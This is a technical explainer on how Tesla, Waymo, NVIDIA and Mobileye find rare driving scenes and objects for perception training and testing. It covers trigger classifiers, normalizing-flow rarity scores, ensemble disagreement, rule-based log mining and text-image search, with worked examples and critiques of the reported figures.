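In Tesla's favour, Karpathy told the conference that his team put as much work into the test set as into the training set, and phucnsp's notes describe the test set as the objective for improving the whole system. Separate scores for each kind of difficult stop sign are much better than a single average. But the "heavily occluded" category can contain only the signs that someone found, and a trigger that uses the network's own features tends to find the less heavily occluded ones.

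### Data selection for a single network

In his October 2025 talk on the single network that now drives Tesla's cars, Elluswamy also mentioned collecting data with "small neural networks targeting specific scenarios". These sound like the patent's trigger classifiers, though he didn't say whether they use the main network's features as input.

Tesla now had far more data to choose from. Elluswamy said its fleet produced 500 years of driving data every day, more than the company could ever store, according to Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*. That is about 4.4 million hours a day, or more than 1,500 times the length of the whole data set of one million clips that Karpathy described in 2021.

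Tesla's other method, comparing the network's predictions with what happened, could catch a half-covered stop sign without a trigger for foliage. Suppose a driver notices the sign and starts to brake 60 metres before the line, while the network, running in the background, would have kept going at 30 miles an hour. That difference can set off an upload, even if the sign isn't on a map and has no flickering box around it. This gives the method an advantage over a trigger built from a seed set in noticing new failures, because nobody has to anticipate the cause.

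It still depends on the driver noticing the sign, and the clip shows that the network would have failed to brake but not why. With a separate perception stage, an engineer could see that the box around the sign was missing. A single network might have failed to detect the sign, misjudged its distance, or learned the wrong response to junctions with no traffic.

In a June talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy (2026) said that Tesla's network can also output traffic lights, vehicles and road boundaries, or an explanation in plain language. If the car does the wrong thing, engineers can check these outputs for what the system missed or misinterpreted.

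This probably works well much of the time, but the extra outputs don't control the car. The network might list the stop sign and drive past it anyway, or leave it off the list and stop because the car in front did. A sign missing from the list is therefore worth investigating, but it doesn't prove that the network missed the sign. Engineers could get closer to proof by changing the scene and running it again. Elluswamy showed how a scene could be changed, using a neural network that generates realistic video for all eight cameras. His team used it to make a car on an ordinary motorway cut across the Tesla's path. The equivalent test for a stop sign would be to remove the leaves covering it, which he didn't show.

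Training one network from end to end could also change which details its features preserve. Elluswamy's post, as quoted by Teslarati, describes corrections flowing "all the way from controls to sensor inputs" during training. This should favor keeping image details that help predict what drivers do. For example, drivers turning right treat a stop sign with an "except right turn" plate differently from a plain one, so the network might learn the plate's effect without anyone labeling it. It may not preserve a sign that most drivers ignore. Under the patent's design, trigger classifiers expire when Tesla retrains the network that supplies their inputs, so each new version would need its triggers trained again.

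Elluswamy said less about testing in his talks than Karpathy did. In 2025 he said that a random sample of fleet data is mostly dull motorway driving, so Tesla uses its data-engine methods to build a balanced evaluation set, which he called very tedious work. This set raises the same doubt as the hidden-sign tests, because someone has to decide what it should balance and some trigger has to find the examples. In June 2026 he called evaluation the most difficult problem in self-driving, because a car can drive perfectly for a year and then have one failure that might stop the whole programme. He said that Tesla keeps adding to a database of rare situations, but he didn't want to bore the audience with how it finds them. He gave no figures comparable to Karpathy's 10 per cent or his 40 and 99.

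Elluswamy showed how Tesla retests known failures. In one clip, a car passed close to a pedestrian walking a dog at night, and the driver intervened. A newer network would steer differently, which would change what the cameras record, so Tesla can't test it by replaying the old video. The simulator instead generates new images to match the new steering. In the simulated version, the car gave the pedestrian more room. He said the simulator needs the same data set as the driving network. If that data contains very few signs behind leaves, the simulator may draw them badly for the same reason that the driving network responds to them badly.

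In the abstract for an autumn 2025 recruitment talk, on its *AI & Robotics* page, Tesla acknowledged that identifying failures in the wild and reproducing them reliably is "an increasingly bigger challenge" as networks approach human performance.

A trigger becomes less precise as the network improves, even if the trigger itself doesn't change. Suppose a trigger catches every real mistake and also gives one false alarm every 10,000 miles. If the network makes a mistake every 1,000 miles, the fleet can collect 1,000 mistakes in a million miles. Staff then have to review 1,100 clips to find them, a precision of 91 per cent. If the network makes a mistake only every million miles, collecting 1,000 mistakes takes a billion miles. Tesla's subscribers could drive that far in under three weeks, by the rough estimate of 57 million miles a day, but staff would have to review 101,000 clips, a precision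 of 1 per cent.

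## How Waymo scores the rarity of an object

Tesla's trigger classifiers start from pictures of the object that engineers want, so a person has to think of the object first. *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (Jiang, Najibi and colleagues, 2022) describes a method developed at Waymo that searches for anything unusual, without such pictures. The software scores how unusual each detected object is, and annotators label the objects with the highest scores.

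The method deals with variety within a single class. Annotators give a hatchback, a flatbed trailer and a crane lorry the same label, "vehicle", so a developer who counted labels could learn that its data contains few cyclists but not that it contains few flatbed trailers. In the Waymo Open Dataset, a public collection of Waymo recordings, 96 per cent of the vehicles are between 3 and 7 metres long, so a detector can do well on vehicles overall while doing badly on the longer ones. Jiang and colleagues trained a detector on every available label, and it scored 0.90 out of 1 on vehicles of ordinary size and 0.60 on those over 7 metres.

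Waymo could split "vehicle" into finer classes, but someone would have to list them. The list would probably leave out a motorcycle underneath a trailer, one of the rarest objects the method found.

### From a detection to a score

The detector uses lidar data to build a grid of the scene viewed from above, in which each cell holds a list of feature values, and draws a box around each object. The software then takes the cells inside an object's box and keeps the largest value of each feature. These values form the object's feature vector, a list of numbers that has the same length whatever the object's size.

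Many of these features are correlated, so the software reduces their number with principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of features that vary most from object to object. Jiang and colleagues kept ten combinations and scaled each to the same spread.

The next step estimates how crowded this ten-dimensional space is around each vector. A normalizing flow is a neural network that learns a reversible function from vectors x to points z, chosen so that the points z form a standard bell-shaped cloud. A simple formula gives the density of the cloud at any point, and the density at x follows from it:

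log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det(dz/dx)|

The rarity score is r = −log p(x), so a lower density gives a higher score. The term log p(z) falls as z moves away from the centre of the cloud. The determinant det(dz/dx) is the factor by which the function expands a small volume around x. Where vectors are crowded together, the function spreads them out to fit the cloud, so the determinant is large and the density is high.

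With one feature, the determinant is the slope of the function. Suppose the feature roughly tracks a vehicle's length, and the flow has learned the values in this table.

| Vehicle | z | log p(z) | Slope dz/dx | Log of slope | Rarity score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Family car | 0 | −0.9 | 2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Long lorry | 2.5 | −4.0 | 0.1 | −2.3 | 6.3 |

The scores differ by 6.1, so the density around the car is about 450 times the density around the lorry. In the real ten-dimensional space, the log densities ran from about +5 for the most common vehicles to −25 for the rarest, a ratio of about ten trillion. The scores can rank objects by rarity, but they are a poor estimate of how often each one turns up on the road, so this ratio doesn't mean that a Waymo car meets the rarest vehicle once for every ten trillion hatchbacks.

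Earlier researchers had fitted flows directly to image pixels, which mostly record local texture, and some of those flows gave unfamiliar images a higher probability than familiar ones. Jiang and colleagues avoided this problem by using the detector's features, which reflect what kind of object is in the box. In tests, their flow gave lower densities to vehicles from Kirkland, an area outside the training data with mostly rainy recordings, and much lower densities still to pedestrians passed through the vehicle detector.

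The rarest labelled "vehicles" included trucks, flatbed trailers, a loading ramp and ducts that stuck out of a vehicle. Some were labelling mistakes, possibly including traffic cones. Finding these mistakes helps clean a data set, but in an unlabelled archive a false detection can also get a high score, so an annotator first checks that the box contains a real object.

The team appears to have fitted the flow to objects from both the labelled and the unlabelled recordings. If so, the score measures how rare an object is in the whole collection. A new delivery van model that became common after Waymo labelled its training data could then get a low rarity score, even though the detector has never trained on one.

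### Rare objects and difficult ones

Jiang and colleagues distinguish "rare" objects from "hard" ones. A detector can do badly on a rare object, such as the flatbed trailer, because it trained on too few similar ones. It can do badly on a hard object because the sensor data is too thin, as with a car 70 metres away that returns a dozen lidar points. Labelling more trailers will help with trailers, but labelling more cars at 70 metres may not help much, since a dozen points could just as well come from a bush.

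Waymo filters out hard objects by keeping a vehicle only if it returned more than 200 lidar points and was less than 50 metres away.

The team also used the filter in a second method of finding rare objects, which doesn't need a flow. They trained five copies of the detector from different random starting points and measured how much the copies' scores for an object varied. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0 and 0, where 0 means that a copy missed the object, have a variance of 0.18. Scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7 have a variance of 0.004. High variance can come from rarity or from sparse data, so the team applied the filter and attributed the remaining variance to rarity.

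Rare and hard examples overlap more than the filter allows for. A stop sign half covered by leaves is hard by this definition, yet Tesla used thousands of pictures of such signs to improve its network. The 50-metre limit also looks short for a motorway, where a car at 65 miles an hour covers that distance in 1.7 seconds. The labelling procedure helps with this because annotators label an object's whole track (every frame in which it appears), so a trailer that passes the filter at 40 metres also gets labels from when it was 80 metres away.

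### The experiments

The Waymo Open Dataset contains 1,150 scenes of 20 seconds each. Jiang and colleagues split the main training set at random, kept the labels for 10 per cent of it and hid the rest. Each search could then select 1,268 tracks, about 3 per cent of those with hidden labels, for people to label. The detector labelled the remaining objects. In some runs an auto-labeller did this instead, using five frames at a time rather than the detector's one.

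Large vehicles, over 7 metres long, stood in for rare ones. They made up these shares of the chosen tracks:

- random choice: 2.6 per cent, or about 33 tracks
- disagreement among detectors: 13.7 per cent, or 174
- disagreement with the filter: 24.6 per cent, or 312
- the flow: 30.6 per cent, or 388
- the flow with the filter: 31.9 per cent, or 404

The team then retrained the detector on each set of labels. The scores below are average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the detector's precision and recall.

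| How the extra tracks were chosen | Labels for other objects | All vehicles | Ordinary (3–7 m) | Large (over 7 m) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No extra tracks | None | 0.845 | 0.853 | 0.378 |
| No extra tracks | Detector | 0.854 | 0.864 | 0.350 |
| At random | Detector | 0.873 | 0.881 | 0.355 |
| Disagreement | Detector | 0.869 | 0.879 | 0.353 |
| Largest predicted boxes | Detector | 0.865 | 0.871 | 0.498 |
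| Worst actual errors | Detector | 0.865 | 0.875 | 0.341 |
| Largest actual boxes | Detector | 0.869 | 0.875 | 0.583 |
| Disagreement with filter | Detector | 0.886 | 0.893 | 0.478 |
| Flow | Detector | 0.882 | 0.888 | 0.483 |
| No extra tracks | Auto-labeller | 0.902 | 0.910 | 0.419 |
| Flow | Auto-labeller | 0.906 | 0.913 | 0.533 |
| Flow with filter | Auto-labeller | 0.904 | 0.909 | 0.571 |
| Every track labelled by people | Not needed | 0.895 | 0.900 | 0.602 |

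Selecting examples by disagreement alone found five times as many large vehicles as random selection, but the retrained detector was no better at detecting them. With the filter, its score on large vehicles rose from 0.353 to 0.478. Selecting the examples with the worst actual errors gave the lowest score of all on large vehicles, and isn't possible in practice because it requires the hidden labels. These results support the claim that hard examples use up the labelling budget without improving the detector much.

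The results for the flow are less clear-cut. A crude rule that picked the objects with the largest predicted boxes beat the flow on large vehicles by 0.498 to 0.483. The rule did worse on ordinary vehicles, probably because, as the team suggests, it missed other kinds of rarity. The test defined rare as large, which favoured a search for large boxes. *VLMine* (2024), which later used the flow method as a baseline on the same data set, describes length and height as far from ideal for testing performance on the long tail.

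The auto-labeller accounts for nearly all of the improvement on ordinary vehicles. Without any extra human labels, it brought the overall score to 0.902, slightly above the 0.895 that the detector reached when people supplied every label. Rare example mining helped on large vehicles, raising their score from 0.419 to 0.571, a gain of 36 per cent. The gain in the abstract is 30.97 per cent because it is measured from a different auto-labelled model, which scored 0.436 and used 13 per cent of the labels.

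The team also tested larger budgets. With 6 per cent of the remaining tracks instead of 3, the score on large vehicles reached 0.612, just above the fully labelled detector's 0.602. The team describes this as full parity using 16 per cent of the human labels. With 9 per cent of the remaining tracks, the score was 0.606.

That parity depends on a lenient definition of a correct detection. The main test accepts a box if its overlap with the true box is at least 0.5, where overlap is the volume the two boxes share divided by the total volume they cover. Suppose a lorry is 12 metres long and the detector draws a box around the first 7 metres, with the right width and height. The overlap is 7/12, or 0.58, so the detection counts as correct, although the planner would get no information about the last 5 metres. A stricter test requires an overlap of 0.7 and would reject this box.

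Jiang and colleagues report the stricter test in a supplement. With the 6 per cent budget, the detector scored 0.415 on large vehicles, while the fully labelled one scored 0.458. On the 5 per cent of vehicles that the flow ranked as rarest, the scores were 0.126 and 0.178, and raising the budget to 9 per cent lifted the first only to 0.152. For pedestrians, the team used a 10 per cent budget and the lenient test. On the rarest 5 per cent, the detector scored 0.060 with rare example mining and 0.038 with random choice. Even the fully labelled detector did badly on these pedestrians, scoring 0.111. Some of the "rarest" objects may be labelling mistakes, which would lower every score.

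The 1,150 scenes total 6.4 hours of driving. Waymo's fleet records that much about every 20 seconds, based on a rough estimate of 4,000 cars each driving 200 miles a day. The paper lists the size of the data set as a limitation. An archive thousands of times larger would contain far more strange vehicles, but also far more reflections, sensor faults and false boxes that could displace them from the top 1,268 places.

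### Objects that never get a score

The flow can score an object only if the detector has drawn a box around it. Suppose an archive contains 1,000 rare vehicles and the detector misses 100 of them in every frame. Those 100 are the worst perception failures of the thousand, but they have no feature vectors, so they don't appear in the ranking.

Engineers could make the detector report weaker detections, which would add some of the missing vehicles but also many false boxes for annotators to reject. Working with tracks also helps, because one detection in one frame is enough to get the whole track labelled. Using several detectors helps in a similar way. If one of the five gives an object 0.9 and the others miss it, the variance is still 0.13, but if all five miss it, there are no scores to compare. *Uncertainty Meets Diversity* (2025), a paper on detecting objects indoors, also lists undetected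 objects as one reason that estimates of a detector's uncertainty are unreliable.

Retraining can reinforce such a miss. If neither the annotators nor the auto-labeller marked a vehicle, it counts as empty road in the training data, and the detector learns not to report it.

Even when the detector draws a box around a rare object, the object can get a low rarity score. If the detector splits a long trailer into two boxes, for example, each may have features much like a van's and so score low. Tesla's trigger classifiers have the same weakness.

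### NVIDIA's test against human experts

Two years before the Waymo paper, NVIDIA, which sells chips and software for automated cars, tested a search based on disagreement alone. Haussmann, Fenzi and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Active Learning for Object Detection*, trained several copies of a camera-based detector. At each position in an image, every copy gives a probability p that an object is there. Their preferred score is the mutual information:

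I = H(average of p) − average of H(p)

H is the entropy, which is highest when p is 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 or 1. If one copy gives 0.99 and another 0.01, the score is 0.64. If both give 0.5, the score is 0 because the probabilities are the same, even though each is as uncertain as possible. The software ranks images by the highest score in each. Low probabilities also count, so a copy can contribute to the score without drawing a box. But if every copy gives an object a probability near zero, the object adds almost nothing to the score.

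The main experiment concerned people and bicycles at night, which were scarce in the 850,000 images used to train the original network. Eight copies of the network scored two million night images, and the software selected 19,000 of them. Experts separately chose 19,000 images that they thought would help. The team trained one network with each selection added to the training images, and repeated the comparison with three different splits into training and test images. The table gives the average improvement over the original network, in per cent.

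| Object | Test images taken from | Trained on experts' choice | Trained on disagreement's choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bicycle | Both selections | +1.36 | +5.94 |
| Bicycle | Experts' selection only | +2.28 | +3.18 |
| Person | Both selections | +0.74 | +3.28 |
| Person | Experts' selection only | +1.28 | +1.35 |
| Car | Both selections | +0.62 | +1.07 |
| Car | Experts' selection only | +0.58 | +0.28 |

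The figure in the paper's conclusion, "up to 4×" the improvement from the experts' selection, comes from the test on images from both selections. Half of those images were chosen by disagreement, so the test favoured the network trained on images chosen the same way. On the experts' test images, selection by disagreement gave better results for bicycles, about equal results for people and worse results for cars. That is still a good result for software, because this test favoured the experts. A random sample of night driving would have been fairer to both, but the paper reports no such test.

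Labelling time for the two selections differed by less than 5 per cent, although the software's images contained about 12 per cent more objects. The experts often picked runs of similar frames from the same video, which may partly explain why their selection did worse.

The two papers do conflict on whether disagreement, without a filter, is better than random choice. In Waymo's experiment, it was no better. When Haussmann and colleagues also tested this on their research data, adding the 200,000 images with the most disagreement gave a score of 75.3, compared with 73.4 for random images and 68.0 for those with the least disagreement.

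The difference may arise because NVIDIA selects whole images for labeling, while Waymo selects single tracks. When NVIDIA selects an image because of one doubtful cyclist, annotators also label everything else in it. A Waymo track with only a dozen lidar points takes a place in the labeling budget and adds no other objects. NVIDIA's night cyclists were also rare in Waymo's sense, since the original network had trained on few of them, so more examples could be expected to help. If so, the papers mostly agree, and selecting data by disagreement works well when the disagreement comes from a shortage of examples. Nobody has shown this directly, because the papers used different sensors, budgets and measures.

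In NVIDIA's night experiment, people had already identified the problem and used recording metadata to shortlist the two million images. The software then collected good examples of that known weakness. Waymo's flow comes closer to finding unknown weaknesses, because it can rank flatbed trailers without anyone naming them first.

### Rarity scores in 2025 and 2026

Waymo's more recent publications on rare scenes describe other methods. *WOD-E2E* (2025) describes a search of Waymo's driving logs with hand-written rules and language models, and Waymo (2026) describes a simulator that generates rare scenes before its cars encounter them. The original problem is still open. *SemLT3D* (2026) names variety within rare classes as a difficulty for camera-only detectors.

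Other groups have continued to look for outliers among feature vectors. *Concept-based Explainable Data Mining with VLM for 3D Detection* (2025) compresses the vectors and runs an outlier-detection algorithm on the result. *ALOOD* (2026) compares detected objects with a language model's representations. It also lists earlier work that tried normalizing flows and two simpler outlier measures on features from another lidar detector. In GM's *Scaling world understanding for autonomous systems without equivalent cost scaling*, a lightweight detector first produces boxes and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the objects), and only a small number of cases go on to compute-heavy analysis. An object that the detector misses may never reach the later stages.

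*Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes a method that gives each lidar point an anomaly score, so an object can be scored even if it has no box. In the paper's pictures, the method picks out armchairs, fallen branches, packages and yoga mats. In forest scenes, two older methods wrongly marked tree trunks as anomalies, and the new one did not. These are selected examples. An object that returns no lidar points would still have no score.

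Two papers from 2026 measure rarity by counting words or named elements. In *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026), the rarity of an element e is:

r(e) = log((N + α) / (n + α))

N is the number of images, n is the number that contain the element, and α is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The collection held roughly 200,000 images, since the top 1.25 per cent came to about 2,500. An element found in 20 images would score about 9.2, and one found in half of the images would score about 0.7. The method adds up the scores in each image, then reduces the total for images with long lists of objects. People review the highest-ranked images. *TaCarla* (2026) applies a similar formula to the words in written descriptions of driving scenes.

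These scores are easier to interpret than a density in ten dimensions, because a reviewer can see which element made an image rare. But the description has to name an element before it can be scored. If it calls a flatbed trailer a "truck", the trailer counts as a truck, and the scores again don't reflect the variety within the class.

By contrast, the automatic screening in *nuReasoning* (2026) rates a clip highly only if something unusual made the car brake, steer, wait or otherwise change its behaviour. An armchair on the pavement that the car can safely ignore wouldn't qualify. This probably saves reviewers a lot of time. However, if the software is driving and fails to detect an armchair in the car's lane, the car may not react before hitting it, and the screening would treat the approach as ordinary driving.

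## How Waymo filtered millions of miles for unusual road users and scenes

By late 2014, one of Google's test cars in Mountain View, California, had come across a woman in an electric wheelchair chasing a duck around the road with a broom. Staff at Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, have told many similar stories.

Chris Urmson, who led the project, gave a first-hand account in his 2015 TED talk, *How a driverless car sees the road*, saying the car managed to "slow down, and drive safely". Waymo's blog post *Top 5 questions about self driving cars in Austin* (2015) confirms that the scene happened. *For Google's self-driving cars, learning to deal with the bizarre is essential* (Johnson, 2014) gives a less flattering version, in which the car was "apparently perplexed" and did not go any further.

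Both versions may be true, since Google wanted the car to stop. According to Government Technology's *Google tests autonomous cars for weird situations on surface streets*, Urmson told a symposium that the car should recognise a weird situation and wait for it to end. The article adds that a human driver might have gone past the woman once there was a gap. Automotive Testing Technology International reports that the car waited and then continued.

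The car coped, and none of these accounts mentions a perception failure, but there may still have been one. Waymo's *Scenes from the street, June 2015* (2015) explains that the software sorted moving objects into vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, and that the car slowed down or stopped when the software was uncertain. A woman in a wheelchair doesn't clearly belong to any of those classes, and Urmson didn't say how the software labeled her. Even if the label was wrong, the car would still have stopped, because lidar measures an object's position regardless of its label.

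Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, described unusual encounters in Scale AI's *Data-Driven AI for Autonomous Vehicles With Dmitri Dolgov of Waymo* (2021). They included people dressed as dinosaurs for Halloween, a truck that made bubbles, and a drunk cyclist weaving through traffic with a stop sign on his back. A detector would be correct to report this stop sign, but the car shouldn't obey it.

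Another was a motorcycle still travelling at 70 miles an hour some time after its rider had fallen off. Dolgov said that software that can't classify such an object can still report that something is moving there and pass this on to prediction and planning. He didn't say how the car responded to the motorcycle or the cyclist, and he gave no failure rates.

Business Insider's *Google's self-driving car hit a bus* lists more of Urmson's examples, including a streaker and a group of people leapfrogging through a junction. The cars avoided all of these, but one hit a bus, which is far more common on the road.

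Waymo also stages odd scenes. The Austin post describes a team that threw piles of loose paper in front of cars on a test track and bought giant stuffed birds from a Halloween shop. But Urmson told the symposium that he would never have thought of the woman and the duck, no matter how long he had to think. Waymo has to search its recordings to find scenes that nobody would think of staging. Dolgov said the examples it finds go into its data sets, and its simulator expands each one into a family of similar scenarios.

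### Eleven categories of rare scene

*WOD-E2E*, a paper Waymo released in October 2025 and presented at the CVPR conference in 2026, is the most detailed public account of such a search. Waymo wanted a public collection of rare scenes for testing end-to-end networks, which turn camera images directly into a driving path, and it sorted the scenes into eleven categories.

| Category | Example of what qualifies |
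| --- | --- |
| Construction | A person in uniform directs traffic |
| Intersections | Another road user breaks the rules at traffic lights |
| Pedestrians | Someone crosses where weather or an obstruction makes them hard to see |
| Cyclists | A cyclist loses control nearby |
| Cut-ins | An oncoming road user cuts across the car's path |
| Foreign object debris | An animal is on the road, or a large box, glass or metal lies in the car's path |
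| Multi-lane manoeuvres | The car merges on a freeway |
| Single-lane manoeuvres | The car meets a vehicle with an open door on a narrow road |
| Special vehicles | The car has to pull over for an emergency vehicle |
| Spotlight | The scene contains an unusual object that staff searched for with Gemini, Google's AI model |
| Others | The scene fits none of the other categories |

Many of these scenes are difficult because of how road users behave. When a car cuts in, for example, the perception system can detect every car correctly while the prediction system fails to predict the manoeuvre. However, the paper describes debris scenes as challenging for perception, and they are one of the three largest categories, along with intersections and pedestrians.

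Some of the criteria in the table are also quite ordinary, such as construction zones and cars running red lights. Dolgov said in 2021 that he wouldn't call either part of the long tail, because Waymo's cars met them regularly. The reviewers who later checked the clips could discard routine examples, but the reported frequency still depends on which examples they considered routine.

### How the rules use automatic labels

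The rules use the auto-labels in the logs, not the video. The auto-labels include the position, class and track of each object, a map, and predictions of how objects will move.

*WOD-E2E* gives its criteria in words, without thresholds. A rule for "interactions with a group of cyclists" might select any clip in which at least four objects labelled "cyclist" stay within 20 metres of the car for three seconds. Checking this against a table of tracks takes very little compute, so it is practical to search millions of miles. But if the auto-labeller draws one box around two of the four riders, the count is three and the rule rejects the clip.

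The duck scene would probably meet the published criteria, which include animals on the road and pedestrians who behave unexpectedly, but only if the auto-labeller recognised the duck as an animal or the woman as a pedestrian. If it missed the duck and labelled the wheelchair as a vehicle, the log would show a slow vehicle going round in circles, which might not match any rule. The drunk cyclist might qualify because he was weaving, but no rule covers the stop sign on his back.

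A rule can't match an object that the auto-labeller missed. For example, a thin sheet of metal lying flat in the lane barely rises above the road, so its lidar returns might look so much like those from the asphalt that the auto-labeller misses it. The debris category covers metal in the car's path, but its rule would have no labelled object to test. The clip could still enter the collection for another reason, such as another car swerving towards the Waymo to avoid the sheet.

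The supplement to *WOD-E2E* criticises an older way of scoring driving for requiring precise annotations, which the supplement considers infeasible for shapeless hazards such as flocks of birds. The mining rules also rely on annotations, so they are probably weakest for the same hazards. Waymo did find at least one flock, shown in a sample video on its *End-to-End Driving* page, but the paper doesn't say which search found it.

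The Spotlight category may fill some of these gaps. Staff used Gemini to search the database for particular rare objects and then selected scenes by hand. If Gemini examined the camera images, it could find an object that the auto-labeller had missed. The paper doesn't explain what Gemini searched or list the objects that staff asked for, and somebody had to think of each object first. (The next section explains how searches by written description work.)

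Waymo could also look for perception failures directly, by comparing the auto-labels with what the car's own software detected, but *WOD-E2E* reports no such comparison. Its rules select scenes that look difficult, whether or not the car's software perceived them correctly.

### From 6.4 million miles to 0.03 per cent

The team tried the search on a recent set of logs and reported how much survived each step.

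| Stage | Miles | Share of the total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logs searched | 6,391,012 | 100% |
| Met the rules | 6,888 | 0.108% |
| Kept by human reviewers | about 2,066 | 0.032% |

The last row follows from the paper's statement that reviewers kept 30 per cent. The paper describes the result as a frequency of "less than 0.03%", which is slightly too low. Waymo's page for a 2025 competition that used the data, *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, gives "less than 0.003%", a tenth of the paper's figure. The mileage supports the paper's figure.

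These scenes are more common than their share of miles suggests. At 30 miles an hour, a 20-second clip covers a sixth of a mile. If the team counted its miles in clips of that length, which the paper doesn't specify, 2,066 miles is about 12,400 clips, or one for every 515 miles searched. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would encounter such a scene about every 16 days. A fleet of 4,000 robotaxis that each drove 200 miles a day would record about 1,550 of them daily. Each kind of scene may be much rarer.

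The 0.03 per cent is also the share that passed the filter, and the true share of such scenes could be much higher. The two are related by the search's coverage:

true share = 0.032% ÷ coverage

The reviewers watched only clips that the rules had selected, so, as with Tesla's hidden stop signs, they measured precision (30 per cent) but not the fraction of all rare scenes that the rules caught. The true share of rare scenes would be 0.032 per cent if the rules caught all of them, 0.065 per cent if they caught half, and 0.32 per cent if they caught a tenth.

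Reviewers kept 30 per cent of what the rules selected. If rare scenes really make up 0.1 per cent of driving, they would have kept only about 0.1 per cent of a random selection, so the rules made their work 300 times more productive. This is much better evidence that the search is highly effective at isolating rare events than the small share of miles that passed the filter, which the paper cites. A filter that chose one mile in a thousand at random would pass about the same share.

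Waymo could estimate the coverage by having people watch a random sample of the rejected driving, though *WOD-E2E* doesn't report such a sample. A sample of 10,000 miles would contain about 19 rare clips if coverage were 50 per cent, and about two if it were 90 per cent. Watching it at normal speed would take one person 333 hours, or about two months of full-time work. Reviewers would miss some hazards, particularly any that don't show up on camera, but they would probably notice a box in the road that the auto-labeller had ignored.

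### Gemini's opinion of what is rare

To compare its collection with other public data sets, the team asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to give each scene a rarity score from 0 to 100. The model received front-camera video and a prompt describing four levels of rarity. Along with the score, it returned its reasoning and a list of factors that made the scene rare. The highest-scoring tenth of *WOD-E2E* averaged about 93, and the collection scored well above the others throughout.

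These scores are a model's judgements, not counts of how often anything happens. The rarity score of Jiang and colleagues, whatever its faults, depends on how many similar objects the data contains. The prompt for Gemini also asked about complexity and risk, so a common scene, such as a crowded junction at weekday rush hour, could score highly.

Since the model saw only the front camera's video, a motorcycle coming up from behind would add nothing to the score. Gemini had also helped choose the Spotlight scenes, so the comparison may favour data containing the kinds of object Gemini notices. The paper calls the method impartial but doesn't compare the scores with human ratings. Given the results, Waymo's collection probably does contain more odd scenes than the others, as expected from how the team selected it.

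### What outsiders can do with the 4,021 segments

Waymo released 4,021 segments: 2,037 for training, 479 for validation and 1,505 for testing. Researchers get video from eight cameras, the car's recent positions and speed, and an instruction to go left, right or straight. The test segments stop after 12 seconds, and researchers have to predict the car's path for the next five seconds. The paper gives the total length as about 12 hours, although the stated clip lengths add up to about 19.

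The release doesn't include the lidar data or the auto-labels, so outsiders can't rerun the rules. They also can't see what Waymo's software detected. They can't infer it from how the car behaved, because the data mixes manual and automated driving without labels to distinguish them. If a car brakes late for a deer, a person may have been driving.

For one moment in each validation segment, human raters compared three possible driving paths for the next five seconds. Every path started with 10 points. Raters took off 2 points for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or slow progress, with further deductions for combined faults.

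To score a new network, software compares its path with the rated ones at 3 and 5 seconds:

score = s × 0.1^max(d − 1, 0)

Here s is the raters' score for a path, and d is the larger of the new path's sideways and forward errors, each divided by the error allowed in that direction. At 25 miles an hour or more, the allowed errors are 1 metre sideways and 4 metres forwards at 3 seconds, and 1.8 and 7.2 metres at 5 seconds. The score at each time comes from the best match among the three rated paths. The final score is the average of the two scores, with a minimum of 4.

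A network can miss an object completely and still get a reasonable score. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 miles an hour and a box lies 40 metres ahead, in the right half of the lane. In this example, the raters gave a score of 10 to a path that is 1.5 metres to the left after 3 seconds and back in the middle of the lane after 5. The other two paths brake hard, and the better of them got 6.

A network that misses the box drives straight on and hits it. At 3 seconds its sideways error is 1.5 times the allowance, so it scores 10 × 0.1^0.5, or 3.2. At 5 seconds it is in the right place and scores 10. Its average is 6.6, more than the 6 it would have scored for detecting the box and braking hard.

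This is an unfavourable example, and the score seems to work better than the usual alternative, average distance from a reference path. In a simulator test described in the supplement, the score agreed with measures such as collisions and leaving the road on the best path 82 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for average distance. But the score can't distinguish a perception error from a bad decision about an object the network detected.

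The paper's evidence that rare scenes are useful for training has the same limit. Fine-tuning a network on the training segments raised its score on an internal test from 7.14 to 7.22, and giving it more cameras then raised the score to 7.30. These are small gains on a ten-point scale, and the paper doesn't report their margin of error or how many objects the network missed before and after.

Some outside researchers have added their own labels to the data. *AnchorReasoning* (2026) marks 395,379 elements that matter to the driving decision, across 416,119 frames. *HERMES* (2026) also annotates the rare scenes. Others use the data only to compare planned paths. *GGDriver* (2026), for example, does this with a network that takes input from four of the eight cameras.

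A researcher could run a camera-based detector on the frames and use labels like those in *AnchorReasoning* to count the marked objects it misses. This would test how well the researcher's detector, rather than Waymo's, perceives rare scenes. It would also leave out anything that Waymo's search had failed to find.

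## How Mobileye and others search driving archives by written description

An engineer can type "tractor covered in snow" into a search box and get matching pictures from stored recordings, without writing a rule or training a trigger classifier. Mobileye has described such a search engine since 2022, and in 2026 it presented Meteor, a system that generates the search phrases automatically.

### From a phrase to a ranked list

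The usual method uses two neural networks, one for images and one for text. Developers train them together on captioned pictures so that each picture's embedding is close to its own caption's embedding and far from those of other captions. The best-known pair is CLIP.

The software computes an embedding v for every stored image in advance. When an engineer types a phrase, the text network turns it into an embedding t, and the software compares the two by cosine similarity:

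similarity = (t · v) / (|t| |v|)

Here t · v means multiplying the matching numbers in t and v and adding up the results, and |t| and |v| are the lengths of t and v drawn as arrows. The similarity is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, roughly measuring "tractor" and "snow", instead of the thousand or so that real ones often have. The phrase "tractor covered in snow" would then become (1, 1).

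| Image | Embedding | Similarity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tractor covered in snow | (0.8, 0.7) | 0.998 |
| Snowy street without a tractor | (0.2, 0.9) | 0.84 |
| Tractor in a dry field | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.78 |

The software sorts the images by similarity to the written description, and a person looks through the top results. Each image's embedding is one short list of numbers that summarises the whole picture, so a snowy road with a tractor 200 metres away might get nearly the same embedding as the same road without the tractor.

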